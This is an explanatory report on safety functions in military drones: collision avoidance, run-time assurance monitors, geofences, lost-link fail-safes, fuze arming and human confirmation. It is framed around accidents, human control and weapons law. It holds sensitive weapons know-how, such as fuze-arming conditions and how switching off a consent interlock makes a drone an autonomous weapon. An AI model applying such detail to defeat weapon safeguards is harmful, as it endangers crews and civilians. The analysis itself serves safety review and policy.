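# Switching off safety functions in autonomous military drones: accidents, human control and the law

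## What a safety function is, and what it means to switch one off

Military drones are uncrewed aircraft and boats that armed forces use for surveillance, supply and attack. People control some of them remotely, software controls others, and many combine the two. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Because nobody is aboard to swerve, hold fire or notice a problem, engineers build in safety functions that do part of that work, such as keeping the drone clear of a mast or keeping its warhead inert near the people who launched it.

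Armed forces can switch off many of these functions, and have to switch off some. A one-way attack drone, for example, carries a warhead and destroys itself by flying into its target. It has to avoid everything else on the way, so its collision avoidance must either stop before impact or exempt one object. How safe the drone is then depends on when that happens, what triggers it, and whether the exempted object is the intended target. A reconnaissance drone doesn't have to hit anything, so anyone who switches off its collision avoidance ought to have a reason.

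The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) defines a safe state as one whose risk is acceptable for the phase of the mission and the surroundings. An armed weapon is therefore in a safe state during an attack ("except to the enemy") but not in a depot. The guide defines "armed" as the condition in which every safety break and switch has become ineffective, apart from the one function that sets the weapon off. Arming a weapon thus means disabling its safety functions in the right order. Because this happens in every weapon that works as intended, knowing only that a safety function is off is not very informative.

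### The terms

In this report, a drone is any uncrewed vehicle in the air or on the water, with any mix of remote and software control, whether or not it comes back. Official definitions vary on this last point. The 2007 guide covers systems that can return or that crews can recover, and it excludes missiles. Read literally, that leaves out one-way attack drones, although the guide lists "unattended munitions" among its examples.

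A safety function is anything built into a drone to prevent an accident or an unintended attack. It may be a sensor and its software, a mechanical pin, or a limit in the mission file. Rules in a manual and well-trained operators are not safety functions, though a commander may offer either as a substitute for a function that is off.

Flight-safety functions, a term that also covers boats, govern movement. Collision avoidance is the clearest example. Weapon-safety functions govern the use of force, for instance by keeping the warhead from arming until the drone has travelled a set distance from its launcher. The Department of Defense's guide lists abnormal movement and vehicle collision separately from inadvertent firing and firing on unintended targets. The distinction is less clear for a one-way attack drone, because the vehicle is the weapon and steering it is the attack. A geofence, a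 software boundary that the drone may not cross, is a flight-safety function on any drone, but on a one-way attack drone it also limits where an attack can happen.

The remaining terms describe what functions do and what people do to them.

A fail-safe is an action a system takes by itself to limit harm when something fails. The usual failure is the loss of the radio link to the operator. The 2007 guide calls for the drone to respond by entering a state that its designers fixed beforehand and its operators expect. Which action limits harm depends on where the drone is. Stopping the engine may be sensible for a drone boat in an empty bay but dangerous in a shipping lane. Many drones in current use seem to have no useful fail-safe for a lost link. According to CSIS, most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link.

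An interlock blocks an action until a stated requirement is met, and that requirement may or may not include a human decision. For example, the guide's rule for firing calls for at least two independent, validated messages in the proper sequence. Each must result from a separate action, and they cannot both come from the drone itself. The messages must come from an "authorized entity", but the guide's definition of that term includes machines, so the rule does not necessarily require a person to decide to fire.

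An override is a human action that suspends or overrules a safety function, as when a pilot steers a drone through a geofence. In US policy, the word means something nearly opposite, an operator using a safety function, the abort command, to stop an autonomous weapon.

Finally, a configuration is the full set of settings with which a drone is sent out, including which safety functions are on. Settings alone can make two drones from the same production line differ more in safety than two different models do. Authorities increasingly approve specific configurations. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a trade-press report, the US Secretary of War signed a memorandum in September 2026 on equipment for defending against drones. When one part of the government has cleared a component, a configuration or a use case, others must use that paperwork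 to speed up their own approvals, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum does not cover attack drones. If the same approach were applied to them, much would depend on whether changing one safety setting counts as a material change.

### Four ways a function comes to be off

The mission design may itself switch off a safety function, as when a one-way drone stops avoiding collisions on its final approach. The trigger matters. If collision avoidance stops only after an operator has confirmed a target, a person has at least looked at something before the protection ends. If it stops at a set location, or when the sensors match a stored image, it will stop whenever the software computes that the condition is met, even if the navigation is wrong or the match is false. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American one-way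 attack drone, were relatively cautious in this respect. Operators largely flew them by hand and gave up control only for the final dive, according to an article on the law and policy site Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*.

A person may also disable the function on purpose. US policy treats this as ordinary. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that weapons with autonomous functions give trained operators clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". A person may disable the function at a workbench long before the mission, or during the mission itself. The decision may be justified. Judging it requires knowing whether the person understood what the function did, had the authority to suspend it, and put anything in its place.

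A person can also disable a safety function by mistake. An operator might choose the wrong menu item, or deliberately select a mode without knowing that it suspends collision avoidance. A function can be disabled without any action by the operator. The 2007 guide warns that software loaded in the field, possibly over a network, could introduce failures if the load is incomplete or incorrect, or if the software does not match the hardware. Its remedy is to treat a drone as unsafe until someone has verified that it is in a safe state. This works only if the display shows the function's actual condition, because a display that repeats the last command will show "on" even if that command never took effect.

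In the fourth case the function was never fitted. The maker left it out to save money, weight or time, or because it expected the drone to fly where there was nothing to collide with. There is no switch to lock and no change to log, so investigators who look for tampering will find none. The crew can do little about it except choose where and when to use the drone.

The developer and the buyer decide which safety functions the drone has and when the mission design ends them, so they are responsible for those choices. Crews and maintainers are responsible for functions they switch off, although a designer who puts a critical switch where a tired operator will hit it by accident shares the blame.

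A safety function can be on and still do nothing, because jamming has drowned out its signal or spray has covered its camera. This is easy to confuse with switching the function off. The Department of Defense counts it as a failure, a term it defines broadly enough to include enemy jamming and decoys as well as coding errors and human error. Checking the drone's settings will not reveal the problem, because they still show the function as on.

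### Autonomy in movement and autonomy in attack

The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on how targets are selected and struck, not on how much else a drone does by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, its adviser Neil Davison explains that a person activates the weapon without knowing exactly what it will strike, or where and when. Sensors and software then compare the surroundings with a "target profile", such as the shape of a military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike.

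The US definition is close to this one. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only targets that an operator has selected, though software may track them, rank them and guide the weapon in. A remotely operated drone is one that a person elsewhere actively controls. The first label depends on who picks the target and the second on who controls the vehicle, so one drone can carry both. Writers also describe the human as "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for autonomous weapons that an operator can watch and halt, and "out of the loop" for those that nobody can. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and little on technical sophistication.

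Software for surveillance, navigation or flight does not make a military robot an autonomous weapon, as the ICRC has said in a paper on artificial intelligence in armed conflict. The ICRC regards landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off and no person chooses the moment or the target, though the US directive excludes mines from its scope. A mine cannot move and has no collision avoidance, geofence or lost-link behaviour (what a drone does when contact with its operator breaks). A remotely operated armed drone may have all three safety functions, each running without human help, but it is not an autonomous weapon if a person selects every target and fires every shot.

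The effect of switching off a safety function depends on the function. Disabling collision avoidance on that drone makes it more likely to hit something, but the operator still chooses what to attack. If the drone's software can find and strike targets, disabling the interlock that makes it wait for the operator's consent turns it into an autonomous weapon with no change to its hardware. Anduril's Altius drones are close to an example of this. Just Security describes their software as able to carry out the whole mission, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether to engage or abort. People have reportedly chosen to run the drones as semi-autonomous weapons, and the restraint lies partly in the design and partly in operating procedure.

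The distinction also helps explain a disagreement about whether autonomous weapons are already in the field. Just Security presents the Russian V2U attack drone as one, citing Ukrainian intelligence and reports that it can find, select and strike targets with no operator involved. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS write that nobody has yet fielded end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest. But their standard covers movement as well as attack. Once given a goal, the drone must plan its own route, navigate without satellite signals and choose how to strike. The legal and policy definitions cover only selecting and engaging targets, and the Israeli Harpy, which could detect and attack enemy radars from the early 1990s, arguably already met them. The ICRC, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), also treats such weapons as already in use. So far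 armed forces have mostly aimed them at objects like missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and often under supervision, and the ICRC worries that these limits are loosening.

Bondar and Mande point out that the software that selects targets need not be on the drone. It can be part of a command system that assigns targets to many drones at once, each of which would look quite simple to a safety reviewer inspecting it.

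### What a reviewer asks

Someone judging a particular drone can work through five questions in order, because each answer depends on the earlier ones.

An account of a drone's safety functions must describe the configuration that will actually be deployed, including its gaps and the condition that ends each function during the mission, so a manufacturer's list of features is not enough.

The operator may be able to switch off a safety function, and so may a maintainer with a laptop, the commander who approves the mission file, or the company that sends a software update. A function that only the factory can disable is different from one that can be disabled from a menu.

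When a safety function is off, sometimes another function replaces it, or the area is actually empty and so provides the protection. Very often the replacement is a human supervisor, and then one has to check what the supervisor can do. The ICRC (2019) listed three needs: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a communication link. Even an attentive operator cannot replace the function if the link has dropped and there is no other means of intervening.

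Whether people remain in control of a drone is a separate question from whether it is safe. A drone without collision avoidance may endanger everything near it even when a person directs each attack, and one that avoids every collision may still strike targets nobody chose. People disagree about how much control is enough. Many people in the debate use "meaningful human control" to describe how far people must understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon. US policy asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which, as the Congressional Research Service points out, does not require manual control.

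States check whether a new or changed weapon meets the law before they use it. This check is called a weapon review, and the reviewer needs the earlier answers to know which weapon is under review. The rules also depend on the type of drone. The US directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a reconnaissance boat with its collision avoidance off, though other rules may still apply to the boat. The directive is under revision because in June 2026 the White House, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

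## How collision avoidance and other flight-safety functions work

Collision avoidance consists of several steps, but a drone's menu may show it as one setting, which can act on any of them. Turning it off may shut down the sensor, so the warnings stop too. On another drone it may stop only the evasive manoeuvre, so the operator still sees obstacles on the screen. A reviewer who reads that collision avoidance was off has to find out which step had stopped.

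### From sensing to handing back control

To avoid a collision, a drone first has to detect the obstacle. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and, on boats, sonar can all do this, but they have different ranges and blind spots. For example, *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) sets out every step of how a flight planner of the same name, developed at MIT, works. The planner's software receives a cloud of points from a lidar or depth camera, divides the space around the drone into small cells and records which cells contain something.

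It then has to work out which points belong to the same object and whether that object is moving. If an empty cell fills and has few fixed neighbours, SANDO treats it as part of a moving object. The software groups such cells and estimates each group's position, speed and acceleration from successive measurements. A sensor usually detects only one side of an object, so a long object looks short end-on. The tracker can also confuse two objects whose paths cross.

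Next, the software predicts where each object is going. SANDO's tracker estimates acceleration, but its prediction step does not use it and assumes that the object keeps its current speed and direction, because the position error caused by a wrong speed grows in proportion to time, while that caused by a wrong acceleration grows with the square of time. After four seconds, a speed error of 1 m/s shifts the predicted position by 4 m, and an acceleration error of 1 m/s² shifts it by 8 m.

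The software then compares the predictions with the drone's own path and chooses a response. Simple systems follow the planned route until the predicted gap becomes too small, then react. In real flight, SANDO recomputes its path roughly 28 to 56 times a second, looking for one that stays clear of everything it is tracking. The manoeuvre depends on the vehicle. A quadcopter can stop in mid-air, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying, so it must turn or climb. A boat can turn or slow down, though it keeps drifting after its engine stops.

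Finally, control has to go back to whoever or whatever was steering before. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of doing this. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger clears. Near the limit that triggers the system, this can make the vehicle switch rapidly between the safety system's commands and the original ones, which wears out the motors that move its controls. A latched system keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as a clear course or a person's approval.

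### Broadcast positions and onboard sensing

A drone can also use cooperative collision avoidance, in which each craft broadcasts its own position and the receivers check for conflicts. Many aircraft do this with ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), which usually takes the position from GPS. Ships have a similar system called AIS. The equipment is light and cheap and works in fog and darkness. Because each message identifies its sender, the receiver has much less tracking to do.

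The US Army tested a system of this kind in December 2020 at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri. According to a University of Maryland news article from January 2021, soldiers flew two drones into the path of a third, which veered away several times from different angles. The two drones carried transceivers, and the third drone's computer picked up their signals. The test is decent evidence that the software could plan an escape in time, but it doesn't show whether the drone would have noticed an aircraft without a transceiver.

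In war, enemy aircraft do not broadcast their positions, and friendly ones often keep radio silence because a transmission gives away where they are. Jamming can drown out the broadcasts or the satellite signals that the positions come from. Spoofing, which means sending false satellite signals, makes aircraft broadcast the wrong position. Masts, trees and swimmers never broadcast. A drone can therefore receive the same empty channel whether the sky is empty or full of aircraft with their transmitters off.

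Onboard sensing avoids this problem because it does not need the other craft's help, but it has drawbacks in weight, power and range. Radar and lidar also emit energy that an enemy may detect, which makes them less suitable for a drone that has to stay hidden. Cameras emit nothing, but they need light and a clean lens. In Military Embedded Systems' *Multi-layer conflict avoidance for military and commercial drones in shared airspace* (2025), Ray Adams, a former air traffic controller, calls GPS and ADS-B fragile and adds that even top-tier sensors on a drone cannot see everything. His company sells an alert system based on ground radar, so he has a commercial interest in both criticisms, but his point about onboard sensors fits SANDO's results.

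### The distance needed to stop

Detecting an obstacle helps only if there is enough room left to act. Suppose a drone is moving at speed v when an obstacle comes into sensor range. During the delay t, while the software senses, tracks and decides, the drone keeps its speed and covers v·t. Then it brakes with a constant deceleration a. It takes v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The total is

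d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Suppose a boat is travelling at 15 m/s (about 29 knots), begins to slow 1 s after detecting an obstacle, and decelerates at 1.5 m/s². It covers 15 m before it begins to slow and 75 m while slowing, so it needs 90 m to stop. If its sensors detect the obstacle at 100 m, it stops with 10 m to spare.

A delay of 2 s instead of 1 s would remove that margin. The boat would need 105 m to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s. The delay may be even longer if a person has to react before the boat brakes. The calculation also assumes that the obstacle stays still. With a 1 s delay, the boat takes 11 s to stop. In that time another vessel approaching at 5 m/s would cover 55 m, so the boat would have to detect it 145 m away.

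Speed matters most, because the braking distance grows with its square. At 20 m/s the same boat needs about 153 m to stop, so it would reach an obstacle first seen at 100 m at more than 12 m/s, even with collision avoidance on and working correctly. With these figures, the boat can stop within 100 m only if its speed is about 15.9 m/s or less. A speed limit in the settings is therefore a flight-safety function too, and someone who raises it can defeat collision avoidance without changing the collision-avoidance setting.

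### Run-time assurance

The formula gives the last moment at which braking still works. The designer must also ensure that the drone brakes at that moment, even if a neural network that nobody can fully check is steering it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that testing and verification before deployment cannot guarantee that such a system will meet only situations its developers anticipated, and recommends adding a safeguard that operates while the system is running.

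In run-time assurance, a complex controller steers the vehicle, and a much simpler, verified component sits between that controller and the motors. In the classic version, the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to leave its safe range. If it is, the monitor switches control to a backup controller that can perform only a simple manoeuvre, such as braking or levelling off. The pattern has spread to flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work.

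The monitor has to check whether the vehicle can still avoid a collision, which is stricter than checking that it hasn't hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no driver could now prevent the crash. They define the safe set as the states from which the vehicle can still obey the rule for all future time. For a vehicle heading straight for a wall, the edge of that set is the braking distance, v²/(2a). The monitor has to act before the vehicle crosses that edge, with some allowance for delay.

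This arrangement lets developers update the complex controller without reverifying the monitor and backup, because the safety argument does not depend on that controller. The complex controller can even be a human pilot. But if it is a program, the designers may have relied on the monitor to catch mistakes they could not rule out by checking the program itself. Switching off the monitor leaves the drone with that program alone. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance should not replace all confidence in the complex controller.

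The monitor can also fail, because it needs correct information about the vehicle and its surroundings and its software may contain errors. Every drone running the same copy would share any such error. According to *GURU*, experience with digital controls in nuclear plants has made software faults shared by identical copies the main concern when several safeguards must be independent. The usual defence in those plants is to build the safeguards to different designs.

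### Control barrier functions

A plain switch from full speed to full braking is abrupt, and the pilot or main controller has no control while the backup is active. Control barrier functions allow a gentler intervention. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview paper, explains how engineers use them to prove that a system is safe and to keep it safe while it runs.

The designer defines a quantity h that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive when the vehicle is safe, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The software then permits only commands that satisfy

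dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that the designer chooses. It equals zero when h is zero and grows with h. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it runs out, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. A vehicle that starts inside the safe set and always obeys the inequality never leaves the set.

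The boat also illustrates this, if we ignore the delay. Let the margin h be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, and let α(h) be 0.5·h per second. At 15 m/s, the inequality doesn't restrict the boat when it is 175 m from the obstacle. At 100 m the boat has to brake at 0.25 m/s², and at 90 m it has to brake at half strength. At 75 m, where the margin is zero, it needs the full 1.5 m/s². Someone steering the boat would feel the resistance build up instead of losing control all at once.

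*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on this theory that flew on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The software repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin along the way, instead of solving the inequality directly. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command according to that margin. When the margin is large, the pilot's command passes through unchanged, and when there is none left, the backup command replaces it.

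The team told the pilot to try to break the limits. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor at 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. The system completed all fourteen test points over five flights. Its mathematical model is rather crude because it treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. In the test of g-force limits, the measured force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight lag. A designer can allow for errors of that size by setting the limit some way short of danger.

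### What a guarantee assumes

A mathematical guarantee of safety holds only if its assumptions do. The SANDO planner is a good example because Kondo and colleagues listed their assumptions and also tested it in conditions that break them.

SANDO marks out the whole region each obstacle could reach, whichever way it turns. The region grows as the planner looks further ahead, and the drone's path must stay outside it at every moment. The planner therefore has to know an upper limit on how fast obstacles can move, but it needs no other information about their intentions. Kondo has called this top speed the only thing the planner needs to know, as New Atlas' *MIT’s drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones* reported. The safety proof also requires the tracker to keep its position error within a known bound and never underestimate an obstacle's size. The drone must follow its planned path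 exactly, though in practice a buffer around each obstacle absorbs small deviations. Any moving object the drone is not tracking must be in space its sensors have not yet seen.

The assumed limit on obstacle speed is hard to set in a military setting because nobody can be sure of an enemy drone's top speed. In the flights with moving obstacles, the obstacles moved at about 0.5 m/s and the team set the limit at 0.6 m/s, so the region around each one grew by 0.6 m for every second of planning. If an obstacle might move at 50 m/s, the region would grow by 50 m every second. A high enough limit leaves the planner with no path, as the team acknowledges, but a path planned with too low a limit may be unsafe.

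Kondo and colleagues first tested SANDO's planning separately from its sensing, by giving it the true positions of up to 200 simulated obstacles, about two thirds of them moving. It reached its goal without a collision in all ten runs at each of three difficulty levels. The best competing planner did so in 80 percent of runs at the hardest level. They then made SANDO rely on a simulated forward-facing camera, and its best success rates fell to 80, 60 and 40 percent, mainly because the software detected moving obstacles too late. The camera's narrow view made this test harder than the real flights, in which the drone carried a lidar that covers all directions.

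The real drone avoided every moving obstacle in 12 flights, but one flight came close to the same failure. The tracker registered an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the closest approach, and over the next 2.5 seconds 78 percent of the attempts to find a new path failed. When SANDO has no valid path left, the drone hovers in place, and a moving obstacle can fly into it. Anyone reviewing a drone with a claim of "guaranteed collision-free" flight should ask about sensor range and the assumed top speed.

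### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is the best-documented military example of run-time assurance. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it to take over from the pilot in the last seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented, or concentrate on a target and forget their height. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

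The ground collision avoidance system uses a digital terrain map instead of sensing the ground directly. It combines the map with the aircraft's navigation data and a model of its performance, and repeatedly computes the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery now. When that path reaches a safety buffer above the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, stopping as soon as the aircraft is clear. Because the system uses only this manoeuvre, engineers could verify it beforehand, and pilots recognise it as what they would do themselves.

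The developers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" last. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical in getting pilots to accept the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, meaning a recovery when no crash was coming, would probably make pilots switch the system off.

The team therefore needed to know how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the researchers counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which pulling up would leave the aircraft just scraping the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

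The pilot can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery, start one by hand, or turn the system off. They can also switch from the normal mode to a "min" mode, which has thinner safety buffers for low flying and so offers less protection. The designers also block automatic recoveries during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), and when a subsystem needed for the recovery has failed. An aircraft fitted with Auto GCAS is therefore not protected by it at all times.

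The exemption for landing resembles the one a one-way attack drone needs for its final dive. However, an F-16 pilot can interrupt a recovery from the cockpit, while a drone's operator has to send the command over a radio link.

Testing of Auto GCAS ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The system entered service in late 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

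Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The company was already giving the same figures in about 2019, so the number may well be higher by now. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy was about to install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

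Taiwan's older F-16s have had to wait for Auto GCAS because engineers must first convert their analogue flight controls to a partly digital system, and one that crashed into the sea in January 2026 did not yet have Auto GCAS, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming its absence too quickly. Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot work if that computer has failed.

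### Geofences, lost links and flight termination

A geofence doesn't need obstacle sensors. The software compares the drone's position with a stored boundary and, when the drone gets too close, warns the operator or makes the drone stop, turn back or land. The stopping-distance formula applies here too, so the response has to begin before the drone reaches the boundary. Singletary and colleagues describe earlier tests in which a quadcopter flying at over 100 km/h stopped without crossing a vertical geofence. At 100 km/h, a drone braking at 10 m/s² would need to start braking almost 40 m before the boundary.

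A geofence works correctly only if its position and map data are accurate. If an operator enters the wrong coordinates, the drone will follow the wrong boundary. If a spoofed satellite signal shifts the computed position by 500 m, the boundary effectively shifts by the same distance, and the display still shows the drone inside the boundary even if it has crossed the intended one.

A geofence can also be off. The public documentation for PX4 and ArduPilot, open-source autopilots that run on many small drones, presents disabling safety functions as a routine option. In ArduPilot, the user can enable or disable the fence. In PX4, the possible responses to a lost data link include "disabled" as well as holding position, returning and landing. Finding such a setting on a drone is therefore not, by itself, evidence of tampering.

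Lost-link behaviour begins with a timer, because brief radio dropouts are common. If the timer is too short, the drone abandons its mission whenever it passes behind a hill, and if it is too long, the drone flies on without supervision. A drone boat travelling at 15 m/s with a ten-second timer covers 150 m before it responds. Many small drones then have only a few simple responses. In 2021 Mumu Xu, an aerospace engineer at the University of Maryland, said most drones could do little more than land or fly home when something went wrong. The table lists the usual responses for an unarmed drone.

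| Response to a lost link | When it works | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position or circle | The loss is short and the space is clear | The battery runs down, or another craft flies into the drone |
| Return to the launch point | The drone knows its position and the way back is clear | It hits something on the way, or leads an observer to its crew |
| Land or stop at once | Nobody is underneath | It lands on people, or a stopped boat drifts into a shipping lane |
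| Continue the mission | The planned route is still safe | Nobody can call it back |
| Terminate the flight | A crash here would do less harm than flying on | The drone is lost, and whatever is below takes the impact |

Flight termination is a last resort that deliberately ends the flight, for instance by cutting the motors or releasing a parachute. Test ranges often require a termination system with its own receiver and power supply, so that it still works when the rest of the drone has failed. Termination mainly protects people outside the flight area, but it sacrifices the drone and may harm people directly below. A false trigger would bring down a working drone.

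### When the fail-safe causes the harm

On 25 May 2026, 89 of up to 1,000 drones in a Vivid Sydney festival light show came down shortly after it began over Cockle Bay. The operator, SkyMagic, blamed an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment after take-off. According to the company's statement in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, the change made the drones' positioning less accurate, and some drones started their fail-safe landing procedures. The pilots then sent a stop command, which held the rest of the fleet still in the air, and later brought the unaffected drones home.

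The fail-safe landings did most of the visible damage. The drones were flying above water, a marina and people at work. Nobody was hurt, but a harbour worker said drones had hit the wharf and come down within metres of workers, according to Man of Many's *RIP to the 89 Vivid Drones That Plunged Into Sydney Harbour*. SkyMagic said no drone had left the show's safety boundary, but another worker thought they had looked well outside their flying zone, according to Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay*. About 100 of the drones reportedly carried fireworks (Tomlin, 2026, *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not*). Australia's transport safety bureau said it was gathering information.

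Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, who work on robotics at Queensland University of Technology, drew a fairly positive lesson in an article on ScienceAlert. Safety procedures came into action, nobody was injured, and in their view the response to a failure deserves as much attention as preventing it. That seems fair up to a point, since a drone that has its position badly wrong might fly into the crowd, and coming down inside a closed area may be better. But people were working close to where these drones fell, and luck was probably part of the reason nobody was hurt.

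The landing procedure started because the drones could no longer fix their positions accurately, but choosing a safe place to land requires an accurate position. The whole fleet depended on the same radio environment, so dozens of drones had this problem at once. Auto GCAS, by contrast, does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a recovery based on a false reading could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. That choice makes sense when a pilot in the cockpit can still fly the aircraft. A drone over a harbour has nobody on board, so its designers have to decide in advance how it will respond to bad data, even if the decision is that it should do nothing.

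## How arming, target limits and abort functions work on armed drones

An armed drone can kill people while it flies, after it lands and, if its warhead fails to explode, for as long as it lies where someone may pick it up. Designers therefore set several conditions that must be met after launch before the warhead can explode, each meant to guard against a different failure. Some work entirely on board, while others need a person to act over a radio link, which is often weakest just before impact.

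### Arming the warhead

A fuze sets off a drone's warhead, but it must also prevent an explosion until the drone is well away from its crew. An earlier revision of the US military's fuze standard, reproduced on the website eMilSpec, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent accidental arming by itself. The two must respond to different physical conditions, and at least one must respond to something that happens after the launch has begun. Designers should also avoid relying on conditions that the fuze might meet before launch, since a fuze that armed on vibration alone, for example, could arm in a truck.

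A shell fired from a rifled gun accelerates enormously and spins, and neither happens while it is carried in a truck, so its fuze can use both as signals to arm. A quadcopter lifts off so gently that a soldier carrying it can produce much the same motion. Its designers have to use other signals, such as airspeed, height or distance travelled, which a faulty sensor or a false satellite position can corrupt.

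The standard also requires a delay long enough for the weapon to reach a safe distance. A timer is the simplest way to provide this delay, but it doesn't measure distance. If the crew is safe at 100 m and the drone leaves at 15 m/s, a 7 s delay lets it travel 105 m before it arms. In a headwind that cuts its ground speed to 10 m/s, it arms after only 70 m, and a quadcopter hovering over its launch point arms directly above the crew. Requiring a minimum measured distance as well as the delay prevents the drone from arming too close, as long as the measurement is right.

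None of this needs a radio link. However, most fuzes belong to munitions that never come back, whereas a drone may have to return with its warhead unused. The Defense Standardization Program (2026), which manages the Pentagon's technical standards, therefore lists a separate guideline for remotely controlled fuzes that are "safe and recoverable". If the link to such a fuze breaks before the arming command, the warhead stays inert, but if it breaks afterwards, the warhead stays live unless the fuze can make itself safe.

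Reviewers have no settled procedure for checking these functions. NATO's munitions safety centre, MSIAC, concluded in *L-297 Loitering Munitions* that no existing safety programme is a sound match for loitering munitions, which are one-way attack drones that can circle while an operator looks for a target. Airworthiness rules are an alternative, but MSIAC knew of no maker that had developed a loitering munition to meet them. A US memorandum of July 2025 gave weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones, which is a short time to review weapons that fit neither set of rules.

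### Limits on place, time and target

After the warhead is armed, software can still restrict where, when and against what the drone uses it. An area limit guards against the drone straying, and a time limit guards against it still searching for targets after the situation its commander assessed has changed. A limit on target type is meant to stop attacks on the wrong kind of object. All three can work without a communications link, though the area limit fails if the drone's position estimate is wrong.

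Time limits also restrict the area a drone can reach. The Russian V2U cruises at 60 km/h for up to an hour, according to Ukrainian military intelligence. With no wind and no other limit, it could end up anywhere in a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres around its launch point. A ten-minute limit would shrink the circle to about 314 square kilometres, one thirty-sixth of the size.

A limit on target type works only as well as the drone's software can recognise targets. The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made largely of foam and plywood, has almost no ability to do this, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. In its usual form, the operator marks a target and the software follows a moving patch of strong contrast without classifying it. If the tracker slips from a military truck to the car beside it, no onboard system will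 detect the mistake. The V2U drone has a neural network that identifies vehicles, infrastructure and human activity, but outsiders do not know which of these its developers trained it to attack, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

### Confirmation and wave-off

Human confirmation is supposed to catch errors that software and maps miss, such as mistaking an ambulance for a command vehicle that was parked in the same place an hour earlier. Unless the operator chooses the target before launch, confirmation requires a working link at the moment of decision. When the American company AeroVironment introduced the Switchblade 600 in 2020, it described a required arming sequence in which a person confirms the target (ASDNews, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems*, 2020). With this design, the warhead should still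 be inert if the link fails before anyone has confirmed a target.

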